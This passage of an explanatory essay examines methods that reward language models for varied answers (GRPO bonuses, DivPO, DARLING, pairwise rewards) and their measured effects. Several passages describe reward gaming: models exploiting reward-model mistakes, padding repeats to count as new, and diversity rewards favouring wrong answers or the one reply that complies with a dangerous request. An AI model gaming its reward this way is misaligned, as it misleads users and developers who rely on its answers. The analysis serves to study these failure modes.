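| λ | Each lighthouse story | The odd story | Odd story relative to the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | −0.75 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | +0.75 |

GRPO makes a text more probable if it scores above its group's average, so raising λ from 0 to 3 makes GRPO increase the odd story's probability as strongly as it previously decreased it. The group needs at least three texts, because two texts would earn the same bonus, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

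The odd premise doesn't replace the lighthouse premise, because its bonus shrinks as more stories use it. In a very large group with λ at 3, the two premises earn the same reward when two thirds of the stories are about lighthouses, since 7 + 3 × 1/3 and 6 + 3 × 2/3 are both 8. The group would score slightly higher with 58% lighthouse stories. Training doesn't reach that mix because the reward credits each story for its own difference but doesn't penalize it for making similar stories less distinctive. Raghavan's competing writers fall short of the best variety for the same reason. A developer could close the gap by giving every story the group's total score, but it would then be harder to tell which stories had raised that score.

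This bonus also levels off quickly. A model gets half of it for two equally common premises, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Going from ten premises to a hundred therefore adds little to the bonus, even though a class of a thousand students would get far more varied stories.

### What training on difference achieved

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, a method that favors varied answers through its choice of training pairs. A model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary preference training would contrast the best answer with the worst. DivPO instead prefers the rarest of the answers that score close to the best, and rejects the most common of those that score close to the worst. Training on these pairs then proceeds as in ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). Rarity can be measured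 by how unusual an answer's words are, by how low its probability is under the model, or by using another language model to pick the most different answer.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to make up people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. It called more than a tenth of them Astrid. Across 10,000 attempts, the number of different names, cities and jobs averaged 24% of the number of valid answers. Training with ordinary DPO on newly generated answers cut this to 8.5%, while training with DivPO in the same way raised it to 54%. The "45.6% more diverse" in the paper's abstract is the difference between the two methods in percentage points. DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's.

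The results for fiction are more modest. When the task was to list five words that might appear in a story with a given title, one version of DivPO produced 75% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6% lower reward. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO lists contained 58, although some, such as "enigmatic", "mysterious", "mystical" and "inscrutable", suggest similar stories. When the original Llama model turned the lists into paragraph-long stories, the stories based on DivPO's words had a vocabulary only 15% larger than those based on DPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't measure how varied the plots were.

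The strongest results come from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, DARLING, resembles the four-story example, but it multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of other answers that differ from it instead of adding the two. A classifier trained on people's judgments of whether pairs of responses were equivalent decides which answers differ. If only two of four programming jokes are alike, because both play on the two meanings of "bug", those two each get two thirds of their quality score and the other two get all of theirs.

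They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The table shows how many distinct answers each model then gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, and how often GPT-4o preferred its answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality.

| Model | Distinct answers per prompt | Quality win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
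| Llama 8B, DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B, before this training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING did better than GRPO on both counts. It also made the larger model more varied than it had been at the start. A set-level reward can therefore bring back answers that earlier training had made rare, at least when they still turn up in groups of eight. Li and colleagues think quality improved because a model that tries more kinds of answer discovers better ones. In competition maths, models trained this way solved more problems both at the first attempt and over many attempts. Quality may also have improved because the diversity term made it harder for the model to settle on whichever answer best exploited the reward model's mistakes.

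DARLING needs a reward model that scores each answer separately. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a diversity bonus with pairwise comparisons made during training. The model being trained writes a group of answers, which the method splits into random pairs. A language model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the method drops any pair where the two verdicts disagree. Winners get a fixed reward, reduced if they are longer than the shortest winner, and losers get a fixed penalty. Each answer also gets a bonus based on how far its embedding is from the centre of its subgroup.

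They tested this on role-playing, in which a model answers in the voice of a given character, with three small Qwen models. After training with the new method, the models' answers formed 15%, 26% and 47% more clusters than after GRPO, and they matched the character's style slightly better. But all three models had been more varied before reinforcement learning. The largest went from 3.28 clusters to 1.98 with GRPO and 2.27 with the new method. The new method also lowered that model's score on a test of basic knowledge in character from 3.11 to 2.60, though GRPO lowered it further.

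To avoid rewarding trivial differences, this bonus switches off when all the answers in a subgroup are very similar. This may limit the bonus's effect, because it gives a model that has already collapsed onto one kind of answer no incentive to produce other kinds.

### What else the reward might pay for

A model trained to produce differences will produce whatever its similarity measure counts as different. With embeddings, that could be a change of tone, length or layout. Two stories about the same lighthouse keeper, one in verse and one as a police report, may well be further apart than two plainly told stories with different premises. A classifier trained on human judgments should be less sensitive to such surface changes, but DARLING's success partly reflects the fact that its classifier learned from the same human labels as the one behind NoveltyBench, so the two probably make similar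 mistakes.

It can be hard to define what counts as a difference, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. A user asks for the name of one shop for a leather wallet and says there is no need to explain. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. The user would probably disagree, having asked for no reasons. The long answers may have come from the quality reward rather than the diversity reward, but they show how padding can make a repeated answer count as a new one.

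A set-level reward can also favor bad writing. An off-topic story differs from everything else in its group, so the bonus has to be small enough, or the quality score strict enough, that the story still earns less reward than the on-topic ones. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparisons with ordinary scores and kept the diversity bonus, the number of clusters rose to 7.7, more than twice the number before training, and the score for matching the character's style fell from 4.99 to 4.22. They conclude that the diversity bonus had dominated training.

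Whether a developer adds or multiplies the quality and diversity scores can change which story wins. In the four-story example, multiplication gives each lighthouse story 7 × 1/3, or about 2.3, and the odd story 6. The odd story would still win if its quality were rated only 3. With addition, it would then need a λ above 6 to win. Li and colleagues chose multiplication because quality and diversity are on different scales, which makes a sum hard to balance. But multiplication needs a meaningful zero, and scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model don't have one, since only the differences between them matter. If the same four stories had quality scores of −3, −3, −3 and −4, the lighthouse stories would get −1 each and the odd one −4, so the repetitive stories would win.

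DivPO's threshold is a simpler safeguard. An answer can be the preferred one only if its quality score is close to the best in the pool. The developer still has to decide how close, and in the story experiments a looser threshold brought more variety but lower rewards.

The danger is greatest where variety is unwanted. Suppose a model answers a factual question eight times and gets it right seven times. Each right answer differs from only one of the other seven, while the wrong answer differs from all seven. If the reward model gives a right answer 7 and the wrong one 3, multiplying each score by the fraction of other answers it differs from leaves each right answer with 1 and the wrong one with 3, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. In maths, this can't happen when a program gives wrong answers zero, because zero times any amount of difference is still zero, but chat prompts rarely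 come with such a check.

Safety raises the same problem. As Dhingra points out, a model should respond consistently to dangerous requests however people word them, so variation is a failure. If seven of eight answers refuse and one complies, the one that complies is the most distinctive. But uniform answers to questions about people can do harm, such as when a model gives every unnamed doctor the same sex and nationality. A developer could sort prompts by type, as Jain and colleagues did, and reward difference only where it's useful. Many prompts, like the question about chronic pain, would still need both approaches at once.

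### Who gets the variety

These rewards compare a model's answers to the same prompt. If a thousand students type the same essay question into separate chats, each receives a separate sample from the same model, so making the samples more varied also makes the answers differ more from student to student.

A provider can easily undo the effect of such a reward after training. If the software writes four stories and shows the user only the one with the highest quality score, nobody will see the unusual story rated 6. A low temperature or top-p can also reduce variety.

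People also rarely type exactly the same prompt. Suppose a model uses the same ten plots equally often, whether someone asks for a sea story or a school story. It earns 90% of the possible bonus on each prompt, but all the users' stories combined have only ten plots. To discourage this, training would have to compare answers across related prompts as well.

Random variation can also affect users who don't want it. Dhingra notes that different users should get different conversations, but each user expects answers that stay consistent with their own preferences. Someone planning a novel with an assistant over several weeks doesn't want the style to change every day. A reward based on anonymous samples doesn't distinguish between the next answer to that person and an answer to someone else.

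More variety within each model also makes models from different companies give the same answer less often. If two models were trained to use each of the same twenty metaphors equally often, their answers would match only 5% of the time, but the second model would still offer no metaphors that the first didn't.

Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts had a similar limit. They clearly increased the variety within each model and in the whole pool, but the models' average positions moved apart less, and didn't move apart at all on one of three measures. Companies that trained separately for difference might arrive at the same alternatives, as the models in Parikh's census tended to. A developer could guard against this by adding other companies' answers to the comparison group, so that a text would get the bonus only if it also differed from what rival models write.
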